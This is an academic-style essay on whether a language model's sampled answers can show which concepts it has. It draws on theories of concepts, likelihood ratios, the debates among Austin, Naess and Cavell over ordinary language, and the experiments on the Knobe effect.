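# Can sampled outputs of a language model show which concepts it has?

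## What could a model's answers be evidence of?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by calculating which words are likely to come next. Philosophers, psychologists and linguists have long studied human concepts, such as knowledge or pain, by observing what people say and asking them about particular cases. In recent years, some of them have asked language models the same questions, often many times, and drawn conclusions from the answers, some about people and some about the models.

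Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 times whether a skateboard is a vehicle and gets "yes" 60 times. (These figures are invented, but a later section reports a real survey on the same word.) The result might be evidence about how English speakers use the word "vehicle" and, through that, about the concept they share. It might be evidence about how the model sorts things into vehicles and everything else, if it does so at all. Or it might be evidence about whether a skateboard really is a vehicle. This last question may seem pointless, since it is hard to see what would make a skateboard a vehicle apart from how people use the word. Whether a whale is a fish is a more serious question. English speakers once called whales fish, and a biologist could not have learned how whales breathe from even a perfect record of how people used the word.

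Philosophers also disagree about what human answers are evidence of. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), in *Experimental Philosophy*, describe an ongoing disagreement in and around experimental philosophy, which tests philosophers' assumptions with surveys and other empirical methods. Some philosophers think that people's judgements about cases show only how they use a term such as "knowledge", or which concept they have, while others want to conclude something about knowledge itself. Most surveys ask whether a word applies to a case, so even a conclusion about people's concepts requires a further inference from their use of the word.

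That inference needs a linking assumption, a premise that connects the answers with the concept, and the conclusion can depend heavily on it. In an example that Sytsma and colleagues discuss, Eric Schwitzgebel wanted to know whether studying ethics makes people behave better, so he looked up how many philosophy books had gone missing from 32 academic libraries. The ethics books were more likely to be missing than comparable books from other parts of philosophy. This counts against the idea that studying ethics improves behavior only if missing books are a fair measure of theft and theft is a fair measure of character.

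Ong (2024), in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, points out that researchers can use the same experiment on a language model to support a claim about that model, about what a system can learn from text statistics alone, or about how people would respond. The last use is called silicon sampling, and Ong thinks it rests on two very strong assumptions: that the model has captured human knowledge accurately, and that a suitable prompt will make it respond as the right sort of person would. Even if both hold, the 60 yes answers are hard to interpret. They suggest that about 60 per cent of speakers would say yes if each answer imitates one speaker, but not if each answer comes from something more like a summary of everything people have written.

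### How the model comes to say yes

A language model is an artificial neural network, made up of a very large number of simple units joined by numerically weighted connections. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. After "To be or not to", for example, a model might assign the highest probability to "be" (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). To write a longer passage, the program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and calculates the probabilities again.

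The picking usually involves chance. Suppose that after the skateboard question the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.4. A hundred runs, each starting afresh, will then produce about 60 yeses, for the same reason that a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads comes up heads about 60 times. The model has not wavered between one run and the next. Its weights are the same throughout, and all hundred answers are readings of a single number, which a researcher with access to the probabilities could simply have looked up. If the program always took the most probable token, the very same model would say yes 100 times out of 100. (How much repeated sampling can add is a matter for a later section.)

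The 0.6 results from two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the network better at predicting the next token in a huge body of text, often trillions of words. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. After "Is a skateboard a vehicle?" it may continue with "Yes", another quiz question, or the start of an argument on a web forum. In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on selected examples of good responses, and then on responses that people have ranked, to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

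Both stages affect what the model is likely to say about skateboards. Ladyman and Nefdt observe in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* that companies keep most details of this later training secret, so an outsider often cannot tell which stage led to a given answer. Ong mentions that when researchers asked GPT for sad stories in the first person, it tended to give them happy endings, and nobody outside the company could say whether this came from the text or from the engineering.

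A program trained to predict tokens could still have concepts. Millière and Buckner call the inference that it cannot the redescription fallacy. The inference mistakes the goal that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does, and it ignores post-training, which has other goals. A network could become good at predicting sentences about vehicles partly by learning to sort vehicles from other things. Whether any network has done so is a question about the finished model, and the answer depends on what one takes a concept to be.

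### What having the concept would take

As a working definition, a concept is whatever lets a thinker or system systematically sort things and draw inferences. This definition is deliberately loose because there is little agreement on a stricter one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes the main positions, which have quite different requirements for a model to count as having a concept.

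The default view in cognitive science is that the concept of a vehicle is a mental representation, something inside the thinker that stands for vehicles and forms part of thoughts about them. The counterpart in a model would be an internal pattern of activity that carries information about whether something is a vehicle and affects what the model does next. Millière and Buckner require both of these properties and a third, that the representation can be mistaken. If flies set off a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees occasionally do too, the state represents flies only if responding to a bee is in some sense a mistake. On this view, 60 yeses are at most a hint that the model has the concept, and a researcher would have to look inside the model to follow it up.

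People who accept mental representations disagree about how they are structured. The classical theory gives each concept a definition, such as "unmarried man" for "bachelor", but philosophers have found very few definitions that hold up against counterexamples. According to the prototype theory, a thing falls under a concept if it has enough of the typical features. This explains why people judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums and classify them faster. A model with a prototype of a vehicle should answer yes readily for a car, less readily for a skateboard and hardly ever for a bookshelf, and its answers should depend on the features each thing has. The figure of 60 seems to fit this theory, since a skateboard is a borderline case, but 0.6 is the probability of a word and doesn't necessarily measure the degree to which a skateboard is a vehicle. The same number could arise if the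 training text came from two groups of writers, one certain that a skateboard is a vehicle and the other certain that it isn't.

Similarity alone cannot explain how people apply concepts. If a surgeon alters a dog to look exactly like a raccoon, most people, including children, say it is still a dog. Such cases have led many psychologists to think of a concept as something like a term in an informal theory, here a simple biology in which an animal's kind depends on its hidden nature. A model with a concept of this kind would keep its answer when only appearances changed and revise it when the underlying facts changed.

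Other philosophers, including Michael Dummett and Anthony Kenny, identify a concept with an ability. To have the concept of a cat is to be able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. This theory is the most favourable to evidence from answers, because we learn about abilities by observing behaviour. It also requires a high degree of consistency. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports models that correctly define an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then fail to apply it in ways that no human who could give the definition would. Such a model has at best part of the ability that the theory requires.

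Another view is that a concept is its role in a network of inferences. For example, "a skateboard is a vehicle" roughly implies that a skateboard can carry something and that a sign banning vehicles bans skateboards. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, whose argument Millière and Buckner discuss, hold that text is rich evidence about such connections and that a model can learn them without contact with the world. They note that many meaningful concepts, such as "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", have no clear object to point to. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the geometry of colour terms inside text-only models lines up with the geometry of human colour perception, which gives some support to the general idea that text carries this much structure. Still, it is not obvious that statistical connections between words amount to inferences. Ned Block's original version of the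 theory also included links to the senses and to action, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward way.

*Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) raises a related doubt with a thought experiment about two communities in very different worlds. They share no concepts, yet by coincidence they have the same vocabulary and the same probabilities of one word given another. A model trained on their text could not determine which community's concepts its words express. The argument requires only that this be possible, however improbable. Its strength depends on the theory of concepts. If concepts are inferential roles, and word statistics reflect those roles faithfully, then the two communities are closer to sharing concepts than the thought experiment assumes. If concepts need a connection to things, the argument is stronger, but there is a known reply. Following Saul Kripke and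 Hilary Putnam, many philosophers hold that a word refers through a chain of use that leads back to the thing. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have argued that a model's words could refer in the same way, through the people who wrote its training text. On that account, it matters whose text the model learned from, even if the statistics are identical.

A pluralist would combine these theories and say that one concept includes a prototype for quick sorting and something more like a theory for considered judgements. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports a similar mixture in models. Models in the study received a description and a few worked examples, then predicted the term that fitted. The study found internal patterns that combined definition-like structure with graded similarity. However, dictionaries already pair many descriptions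 of familiar things with the word the model has to find.

### Words and beliefs

Concepts are distinct from words. A German speaker who says "Fahrzeug" may have the same concept as an English speaker who says "vehicle", and English speakers use "bank" for two largely unrelated concepts. Many philosophers also credit some animals with concepts. Certain birds hide food in thousands of places and fetch the perishable items first, which is hard to explain unless they represent what they hid and where.

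Benjamin Lee Whorf, who studied the languages of indigenous Americans, ignored the gap between words and concepts when he argued that because the Hopi do not talk about time as Europeans do, they do not think about it as Europeans do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reasoning circular. Whorf was also wrong about the Hopi, who kept calendar strings and sundials and talked about time much more than his translations suggested. A researcher who infers directly from how a model handles the word "vehicle" that it has or lacks the concept of a vehicle makes the same kind of inference.

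Beliefs are harder to separate from concepts. Two people may agree about what it takes to be a vehicle but disagree about skateboards, because one of them thinks nobody travels on a skateboard. The disagreement may vanish once both hear about a neighbour who rides one to work. If every belief about vehicles belonged to the concept, hardly any two people would share it, and nobody would keep it for long. This is the standard objection to treating concepts as parts of theories, and there is no agreed line between what belongs to a concept and what is merely believed about the thing. For a model, the practical remedy is to put the relevant facts in the question, so that a stray item of traffic law in the training text influences the answer less.

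### When an answer counts as evidence

The test of evidence in the sections that follow comes from the philosophy of statistics. Ian Hacking formulated it in 1965, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* gives it in full. Evidence supports one hypothesis over a rival only if the evidence is more probable given that hypothesis than given the rival. The strength of the support is the ratio of the two probabilities:

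likelihood ratio = P(answers, if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(answers, if the rival is true)

Suppose the hypothesis is that a model has the concept of a vehicle, and the rival is that it only repeats what people have written about the word. A researcher asks whether a car is a vehicle, and the model says yes. The probability of that answer might be 0.9 if the model has the concept and 0.8 if it only repeats, since people have often written about cars as vehicles. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1, so the answer is very weak evidence that the model has the concept. Now suppose the researcher invents ten objects, gives them nonsense names, describes how each one works, and asks which are vehicles. The model gets all ten right. The probability of this might be 0.9 if the model has the concept and 0.1 if it only repeats. (Coin-flipping would succeed about once in a thousand tries, but the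 descriptions may give hints.) The ratio is 9, so this result is much stronger evidence than the first.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, not their absolute sizes. Probabilities of 0.009 and 0.001 would also give a ratio of 9. An answer that a hypothesis predicts is no evidence for it if the rival hypothesis predicts that answer equally well. The ratio also determines how much to revise a prior probability, because it multiplies the odds. If the prior is 50 per cent, a ratio of 1.1 raises it to about 52 per cent, and a ratio of 9 raises it to 90 per cent. If the prior is 10 per cent, a ratio of 9 raises it to 50 per cent.

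These figures should be treated with caution. Some statisticians accept likelihood ratios only where each hypothesis gives the data a precise probability. "The model has the concept of a vehicle" does not, so the numbers above are judgements, useful mainly because they make a researcher state what the rival hypothesis predicts. Error Statistics' *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014) objects that anyone who keeps looking can find a rival that fits. For example, the hypothesis that a model has a 60 per cent tendency to say yes to this exact sentence fits the skateboard result as well as any hypothesis could, but explains nothing. This is a good reason to name the rivals before collecting the answers. Hacking himself later doubted that a given ratio means the same strength of evidence in every application. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) agrees that this is a problem but argues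 that proper calibration could solve it.

The rival explanation that needs most attention is repetition. In its crudest form, the model has memorised its answers, like the machine in Block's thought experiment that looks up every reply in a giant database of possible conversations. Millière and Buckner reject that as a literal account because models, although they memorise some passages word for word, also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. A subtler and more plausible form is that models do well on cases close to familiar examples and badly elsewhere. The evidence for this is that superficial changes to the wording of a task can make performance collapse. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, decoded a simple code correctly in 51 per cent of cases when the solution was a probable sentence, but in only 13 per cent when it was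 an improbable one, although the code worked in the same way in both.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tests models on tasks in which correct output is improbable as ordinary text. Some tasks require the model to insert irrelevant verbs into what it writes, and others require it to translate using made-up rules that change vocabulary, word forms and word order. A program that produced only plausible-sounding text should do badly at these tasks. The paper therefore takes its results, across several kinds of rule, as evidence that the models work partly through meaning, though it concedes that the results for any single rule might have another explanation. If the argument holds, it weakens repetition as a general account of language models, but it does not show whether a model's answers about vehicles come from a concept or repeat old arguments about skateboards.

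For the 60 yeses the ratio is probably close to 1, because a model that echoes a divided body of writing would say yes some of the time, and so would a model with a human-like concept that has a blurred edge. The yeses are therefore very weak evidence about the model's own concept. They are more useful to someone studying English usage, because a model that repeats what people have written is, to that extent, a source of information about what they have written. That researcher still has to consider whose writing it was. Ong notes that training text comes mostly from Western, educated and rich countries, and within them mainly from young people who use the internet heavily.

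## Can a competent speaker say what a word means without a survey?

A researcher who speaks English can study how English speakers use "vehicle" without a model or a survey, by asking herself whether she would call a skateboard a vehicle. Many philosophers worked this way in the 1950s, and their critics accused them of guessing about other people. To defend the method, they had to explain why one speaker's judgment should count as evidence about a language that millions share. A further question is whether that explanation also applies to a language model.

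### Austin's donkeys and Naess's questionnaires

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin studied responsibility through the excuses people make, asking "what we should say when". On Saturday mornings he and a few colleagues took a family of related words, followed the dictionary from one to the next, and invented situations in which to try them out. Chapman (2023), in *When Arne met J. L.*, describes how much Austin valued working slowly and reaching agreement. He thought that once the group agreed, it had data, even "experimental" data, which it could then explain.

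In J. L. Austin's best-known example, two neighbours keep donkeys in the same field, and one of them decides to shoot his own. In the first story he takes aim, fires, and finds that he has killed his neighbour's donkey. In the second he aims at the right donkey, but the animals move as he fires and he hits his neighbour's. Most readers say that he shot the donkey by mistake in the first story and by accident in the second, though the two phrases can seem interchangeable before one hears the stories. The distinction is conceptual, since the phrases apply to different cases, and a reader can confirm it by considering the stories herself, without a survey.

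In 1934 the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess joined the discussions of the Vienna Circle, a group that wanted philosophy to meet scientific standards. He noticed that its members often appealed to the common meaning of a word without checking it with ordinary people, and he distrusted such claims. He also met the logician Alfred Tarski there, whose account of truth held, roughly, that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Tarski believed that this agreed with how ordinary people use the word "true", but Naess doubted it and set out to ask them.

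Taylor Murphy's *Experimental Philosophy, 1935–1965* (2014) describes how Arne Naess asked people with no training in philosophy what truth is and what all true things have in common. He also had them judge whether expressions were synonymous and assess other people's definitions, and he looked at whether age, gender or education made a difference. He found about 37 theories in their answers. Some people thought truth was whatever one can prove, while others thought it was what everyone agrees on or what serves life. Many of these views closely resembled positions philosophers already held. Naess concluded in 1938 that it was nonsense to speak of "the" common-sense view of truth. Reviewers were hostile, and one, Ernest Nagel, predicted that Naess would remain an outcast among philosophers.

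The result counts against claims to know what the ordinary person thinks truth is, but it is weaker evidence about the concept of truth that people use. "What is truth?" is close to a metalinguistic question, one about a word or its meaning, and people can use a word well without being able to define it. Someone who defines truth as what one can prove and someone who defines it as what everyone agrees on might still call the same everyday statements true. Naess later asked narrower questions, such as whether one expression could replace another in a particular context, which come closer to testing how people use words.

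### Mates asks for evidence, and Cavell refuses

At Christmas 1957 Benson Mates, a logician at Berkeley, debated Austin's method with his junior colleague Stanley Cavell at a philosophy conference in Stanford. Several of Naess's collaborators had attended Mates's seminar that year. Hansen's *Must We Measure What We Mean?* reconstructs the debate in detail.

Mates used the example of Gilbert Ryle, another Oxford philosopher, who had claimed that people ordinarily use "voluntary" and "involuntary" only for actions that ought not to be done. Ryle accused philosophers of creating the problem of free will by applying the words to everything anyone does. Mates replied that Ryle's claim describes how people talk, so it ought to be checked like any other factual claim. He gave two reasons not to rely on Ryle's judgment. Speakers are often poor reporters of their own speech, and the experts disagree.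 Austin had written that we may join the army or make a gift voluntarily, and there is nothing wrong with making a gift. Since two Oxford professors could not agree, Mates doubted that a larger sample would.

Even a full record of usage would not have satisfied Mates, because people might apply "voluntary" mostly to misdeeds only because they talk more about what they disapprove of. He therefore described two ways to study a word. One can collect cases in which a person applies it and look for what they have in common, or ask the person what she means and press her with counterexamples until she settles on an answer. He warned that the two methods may not agree. Later work by the linguist William Labov supports this warning. Some Philadelphians told Labov that they never used "anymore" to mean "nowadays", and then did so in conversation.

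Cavell's reply starts by distinguishing two kinds of statement. "We say that someone made a gift voluntarily" gives an instance of what English speakers say. "When we call an action voluntary, we imply that something is wrong with it" tries to explain what such instances imply. Austin had offered an instance and Ryle an explanation.

The central step is that instances of English come from its native speakers, because English is what they speak. An anthropologist who wants to know what people say in English must listen to those speakers or question them, and what they say is her evidence. The speakers themselves do not normally need such evidence, because "they are the source" of it. If each had to consult the others before speaking, there would be nobody to consult. Cavell thought that speakers can be wrong about their language, but that asking them for evidence makes sense only when there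 is some special reason to suspect a mistake.

A poll would therefore be an odd way to settle the disagreement between Ryle and Austin. Ryle generalised too quickly, and any speaker can hear that Austin's counterexample is good English. On this view, Ryle made a mistake about a language he knew perfectly well, and he could have corrected it himself.

Jerry Fodor and Jerrold Katz objected in 1963 that Cavell had confused speaking a language with talking about it. They argued that almost everything native speakers say in ordinary life is part of the language, but that their comments about the language may be wrong. Hansen thinks the objection is partly right, but he notes that linguists routinely rely on speakers' comments, for instance when they ask which of two sentences sounds better. Experts and ordinary speakers give highly similar answers to such questions. Their answers vary much more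 when they are asked what a name or a word for a natural kind refers to. So how well one speaker's answer represents other speakers' answers depends on the question.

Whether a competent speaker needs a survey also depends on how much she claims. Cavell revised Ryle's statement to say that when we ask whether an action is voluntary, we imply that there is something "fishy" about it, but this is also false. Hansen found questions in a corpus, a searchable collection of texts, about whether a fee or a contraception programme was voluntary, and they don't suggest anything fishy. Oswald Hanfling had already refuted the claim without a corpus, by thinking of voluntary as opposed to conscripted military service. One acceptable counterexample refutes a generalisation, and a competent speaker can usually supply one. It is much harder for her to know that no counterexample exists, and harder still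 to know what share of speakers would agree with her.

### The meeting in Oslo

Naess and Austin met in Oslo in the autumn of 1959, a few months before Austin died. The only record is a few pages based on lecture notes, with further reflections by Naess, so Austin's side is second-hand. They discussed a study by Herman Tennessen, a former student of Naess, who had asked 198 adults eighteen questions of the form "Should we ever say ...?" and asked for reasons for each answer. One of the sentences was "I yawn voluntarily", which Austin had ruled out except in peculiar cases.

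Many of those who rejected such sentences said they were too obvious to be worth saying. Tennessen took this to show that no rule of English forbids them. He said that someone trying to decide whether a doubtful action was voluntary might usefully mention a clear case first, for comparison. Austin praised parts of the study but did not accept the result. He said the respondents had given wrong answers about their own usage, and that "voluntarily" was perhaps too difficult a word for them.

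Naess and Austin both wanted evidence about language but disagreed about what kind. Naess wanted to count and compare answers from many people without philosophical training. Austin trusted a few practised speakers who talked a case through until they agreed. He was willing to use recordings of real speech, and according to the notes he planned to, but he would not defer to untrained people's opinions about their own speech.

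They also differed over how to use the data. Naess generalised from observations, while Austin was readier to introduce things nobody can observe directly, such as the distinct act of warning or promising that a person performs in saying something. When Naess suggested that Austin was really testing hypotheses on a panel of experts, Austin saw little need to describe his work that way.

Austin had a point about untrained respondents, since Labov's Philadelphians were wrong about their own speech. But if a philosopher may dismiss any answer that goes against him as a mistake, no survey can count against him. Austin's own procedure has a further weakness, because people who discuss a case until they agree may simply persuade one another. Hansen and Emmanuel Chemla tested this in 2015 with another of Austin's stories. An official hurrying to stop a riot in India drives over a child's go-cart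 lying in the road. Austin said that the official ran over it deliberately but not intentionally, because he never intended to. Participants tended to agree when the story came with this explanation, and to take the opposite view when it came with the opposite explanation. Without any explanation they showed no preference, whereas the donkey stories seem to persuade readers unaided.

### What the speaker is entitled to

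Some of Austin's defenders, including John Searle and Zeno Vendler, compared knowing a language with knowing a game. Someone who sees two white pawns in the same column on a chessboard knows from the rules that one of them has captured a piece, without having watched other games. Henry Jackman replied with a dilemma. If the rules are the ones a speaker has personally absorbed, she may know them without evidence, but whether others follow the same rules is an empirical question. If the rules belong to the community, she may have them wrong, like the man in Tyler Burge's example who speaks English competently but believes that one can have arthritis in the thigh.

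Hansen responds by reading Cavell's statements about what "we" say as proposals. A mother who tells her children "We send thank-you cards in this family" does not need to have counted the cards, and pointing out that the family has never sent any does not refute her. The right challenge would be "That's not for you to say." In the same way, any speaker of English may propose how to use an English word, and the proposal succeeds if others take it up. On this reading, Austin's go-cart commentary is part of his case for a distinction, and the experiment does not show that he was wrong to propose that distinction.

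In *No Picnic*, Sandis (2021) objects that Cavell expressly denied that philosophers institute norms. On Sandis's reading, they state existing norms, which speakers know because they have mastered the language. "Bishops only move diagonally" can lay down a rule of chess or describe it, and only the description is true or false. Cavell's remark about fishiness was a false description. A speaker can get a description wrong, but other speakers correct her by reminding her of uses she has overlooked. The evidence always comes from within the community, so a visiting scientist could not use outside evidence to prove every native speaker mistaken.

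Sandis adds that a poll shows only how people use an expression, and they can use it wrongly, as when they say "begs the question" to mean "raises the question". But he grants that a misuse can become correct if enough people keep it up for long enough, and that no formula determines when. So when a word is changing, a speaker cannot always tell from her own mastery which use is now correct. Hamawaki (2021), in *Stanley Cavell on What We Say*, moves Cavell even further from surveys by reading his claims as marking the limits of coherent thought and speech. That would explain why Cavell found counting irrelevant, though a speaker can presumably misjudge such a limit too, as Ryle did with "voluntary".

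Sandis's version is the most useful for gathering evidence about an existing concept, because a proposal for how to use "vehicle" reveals little about the concept English speakers already have. On his version, one speaker's judgement is evidence, and usually good evidence in simple cases, but other speakers' judgements can overturn it.

### Is a language model one of the speakers?

Cavell's argument depends on the native speaker being one of the people whose speech makes English what it is. It does not depend on how much English she has encountered, so a model does not have a better claim than hers just because it was trained on far more English than any person could read. Cavell contrasts her with a foreign linguist, who may discover that a question carries a certain suggestion in English but needs evidence to say so, and who cannot report it as something "we" do. A model that reports how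 people use "vehicle" is more like the linguist. Its report may be excellent, but only because the text it learned from was a good record of what speakers do.

Taking part also involves more than producing the right words. Williams (2021), in *Ordinary Language Philosophy*, builds on Cavell's idea that people learn a word in some situations and then carry it into new ones. No book of rules guarantees that they will all do this the same way, but they mostly do because they share interests, feelings, and a sense of what is funny or what counts as a rebuke. Williams compares extending a word to the way a jazz musician makes something new of a familiar chord progression. A model learns from writing shaped by what people share, and it might learn to extend words much as they do. We would have to compare it with people to find out whether it does, and Cavell said a native speaker does not normally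 need that kind of check.

Both reconstructions give reason to doubt that a model can speak for "us". If statements about what "we" say are proposals, "That's not for you to say" is a fair reply to a model, at least until people accept the model as one of them. If they are descriptions that speakers correct among themselves, a model can withdraw a claim when a user objects, but the correction does not change its weights unless its developers train it again. The model's position could change, because people read what models write and may pick up their habits. A model would then influence English as well as reflect it.

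### Meaning without a mind

A model could fail to be a speaker in Cavell's sense and still produce meaningful sentences. If an ant crawling across a beach happens to trace the words "Nero played while Rome burned", it has not said anything about Nero. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, asks whether a model's output is any different. He sets aside whether models are conscious or intelligent and argues that their output can have meaning even if nothing inside them does.

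Grindrod begins with theories of how mental states come to be about things. On a leading view, a system needs a function that concerns the world, such as detecting flies. A base model's task concerns only which words go with which, and a model trained on an invented language whose words referred to nothing would predict that language just as well. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière have suggested that post-training can supply the missing function, for instance when people reward a model for true answers. Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively minor stage of training would make the difference, when pretraining accounts for most of what models can do. His reply is weaker the more post-training contributes.

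He then turns to theories of how words get their meaning, on which he thinks models do better. Gareth Evans, for example, held that a community keeps up a body of information around each name. Producers deal directly with the thing named and can add to that information, while consumers only draw on it. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", but we can still use it to talk about Aristotle. Grindrod argues that models are consumers of every name they use. They have absorbed the associated information, as they show by answering questions about the person or place and rephrasing the answers on request, but they depend on people to keep words connected to things.

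The other theory is Ruth Millikan's. She thinks words have lineages. People keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers, and each new use gets its meaning from that history. What the speaker has in mind at the time is not essential. The ant's sentence means nothing because the history of English played no part in producing it. A model learns from an enormous record of past uses, and Grindrod thinks it picks up on the reasons a word appears where it does. A very simple program that chooses each word based only on the one before would capture too little of this for its words to have meaning.

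Critics can reply that meaning requires an intention to communicate. Suppose someone names his dog Castro, after the Cuban leader. When he calls "Castro!" in the park, he uses a name that has been used for both the leader and the dog, and it seems to refer to the dog because he means the dog. The same problem arises with "bank" and with a word like "that", which can refer to almost anything. Evans required a speaker to intend to take part in a particular naming practice, a requirement Grindrod has to drop. Grindrod suggests that the rest of the conversation may settle which meaning an ambiguous word has, and that intentions may be only one route to meaning. This is plausible for "bank" in a paragraph about rivers. It is less convincing for "that", because philosophers who explain its reference without intentions usually appeal to gestures or to what stands out in the surroundings, and a text-only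 model has little access to either. Grindrod accepts that much remains to be done.

The objection applies less strongly to "A skateboard is a vehicle", because that sentence contains no names or pointing words. But a model could output a meaningful "yes" without having judged anything about skateboards, and Grindrod leaves open whether models assert anything.

His account also makes the output less revealing about the model's own concepts. The man who complains of arthritis in his thigh is mistaken because the community determines what "arthritis" means, even when he uses the word and sorts ailments differently. Likewise, "A skateboard is a vehicle" would mean the same whether it came from a model that has the concept of a vehicle or from one that only repeats what people have written, so the fact that it is meaningful is no evidence for either.

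## How do surveys and text collections reveal a conceptual distinction?

A competent speaker can discover a conceptual distinction by comparing two stories about a dead donkey. But she can't learn from her own reaction how many other speakers draw the distinction, or which detail of the stories makes them draw it. Experimental philosophers investigate both questions with vignettes, which are short stories followed by a question about whether a word applies. More recently, they have also searched text collections to see how people use the word outside experiments.

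### From a philosophical dispute to a prediction

Suppose someone acts for one reason and foresees a side effect he doesn't care about. Does he bring about that side effect intentionally? Alfred Mele's analysis of intentional action implied that he never does, while Michael Bratman's implied that he sometimes does. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, thought that what people would ordinarily say could help answer the question but not settle it. In earlier work with the psychologist Bertram Malle, he had concluded that people call an effect intentional only if the agent was trying to produce it. He now suspected that it also matters whether people think the effect is good or bad.

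Chartrand (2022), in *Modeling and Corpus Methods in Experimental Philosophy*, describes how to turn a claim about a concept into an experiment. The example is the claim that the concept of intentional action is sensitive to whether a side effect is good or bad. If so, people's judgments about what is intentional should vary in the same way. Nobody can observe a judgment directly, so the researcher predicts that people will call a side effect intentional more often when it is harmful than when it is helpful. The researcher then turns this into a statistical prediction about two sets of answers and tests it against the null hypothesis that the sets differ only by chance.

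Researchers need a linking assumption to infer a concept from people's answers. Fischer and Sytsma (2022), in *Projects and Methods of Experimental Philosophy*, find the usual one in Alvin Goldman, who holds that having a concept disposes a person to accept correct applications of it and reject incorrect ones. The assumption fails if something unrelated to the concept's content, such as question order, influences the answers. In Knobe's case, it would also fail if people said "intentionally" only because they wanted somebody to blame.

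### The chairman and the environment

Knobe approached 78 people in a Manhattan park and gave each of them one of two stories. In the first, the vice-president of a company tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. The second story is almost the same, with "help" in place of "harm". Of those who read the first story, 82 per cent said that the chairman intentionally harmed the environment, while only 23 per cent of those who read the second said that he intentionally helped it.

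Each person was randomly assigned one of the two stories. The people in the park no doubt differed in age, politics and their feelings about company chairmen, but random assignment tends to spread such differences evenly across the two groups. The groups can still end up unbalanced by chance, and the statistical test accounts for this. If the story made no difference to the answers, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. Knobe could therefore conclude that changing "help" to "harm" caused the difference.

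To check whether the earlier result was peculiar to stories about companies and pollution, Knobe gave 42 other people a story about a lieutenant who sends a squad up a hill and cares only about capturing it. When the order moved the soldiers into the line of fire, 77 per cent said he put them there intentionally, but when it moved them out of the line of fire, only 30 per cent said he took them out intentionally.

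Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, repeated the chairman study with 2,295 people from a random sample of the German population. In the harm group, 90.5 per cent said the chairman acted intentionally, compared with 7.5 per cent in the help group, a wider gap than in nearly all earlier studies. To check the random assignment, they compared the two groups on 22 characteristics, including age, income and personality. The groups differed significantly only in how many people had no children at home, and chance alone would produce about one such difference in 22.

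### What the other designs can show

If Knobe had given everyone the harm story, his study would have been descriptive. It would have shown that most people in the park call this side effect intentional, but not that its badness influenced their answers. Descriptive studies are still useful for testing a philosopher's claim about what most people think. Philosophers commonly asserted, for example, that ordinary people naturally regard free will as incompatible with determinism, the idea that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Sytsma and colleagues describe a study in which Eddy Nahmias and colleagues gave 86 people a story about a universe that someone re-creates over and over, in which Jill steals the same necklace at the same moment every time. In that study, 66 per cent said she stole it of her own free will. Later replications found a notably lower figure, so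 the result is stronger evidence against the philosophers' claim than for the opposite one.

Researchers cannot assign people to a culture or a personality, so when they compare existing groups, they are running a quasi-experiment. Edouard Machery and colleagues ran one using a story about the logician Kurt Gödel. In the story, all John believes about Gödel is that he proved a famous theorem, but a man called Schmidt actually proved it and Gödel stole the manuscript. Participants were asked whether John, when he says "Gödel", is talking about the man who proved the theorem or the man who stole it. About 57 per cent of 31 Western participants chose the thief, compared with about 32 per cent of 41 East Asian participants. The two groups may have different concepts of what a name refers to, but one group was at an American university and the other in Hong Kong, and anything else that differed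 between them could have contributed. A later study found the difference again after making the question clearer, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely.

A single survey can combine a randomized experiment with a comparison of existing groups. The German study randomly assigned who read about harm, then compared the gap between the stories across groups such as immigrants and managers. After adjusting for the other characteristics they had measured, Schmidt-Petri and colleagues found that the gap was about 20 percentage points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among natives, and about 11 points larger among managers than among others. The random assignment lets them conclude that the change of story caused the overall gap, but not that being a manager widens it. They present the group differences as hypotheses for later studies to test.

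### Three explanations of the same numbers

Sytsma and colleagues sort the explanations of Knobe's result into three types.

On an evaluative concept explanation, the concept of intentional action is partly about good and bad, so people who say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally are applying it correctly. Frank Hindriks, for example, compares the chairman's foresight of harm to what lawyers call a guilty mind. If this explanation is right, people should stand by their answers after seeing both stories and thinking them over. Their answers should also follow their own values, so someone who thought the harm was good would answer like the people who read about help. To test this, a researcher would need stories that differ only in whether the side effect is good or bad.

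According to a distortion explanation, the concept concerns only facts such as what the agent knew and wanted, and people misapply it when something distorts their judgment. The most obvious candidate is anger at the chairman. A researcher could test this by making the chairman less infuriating while keeping the harm just as bad, and checking whether fewer people say "intentionally". If the explanation is right, people should also retract their answer once they notice the mistake.

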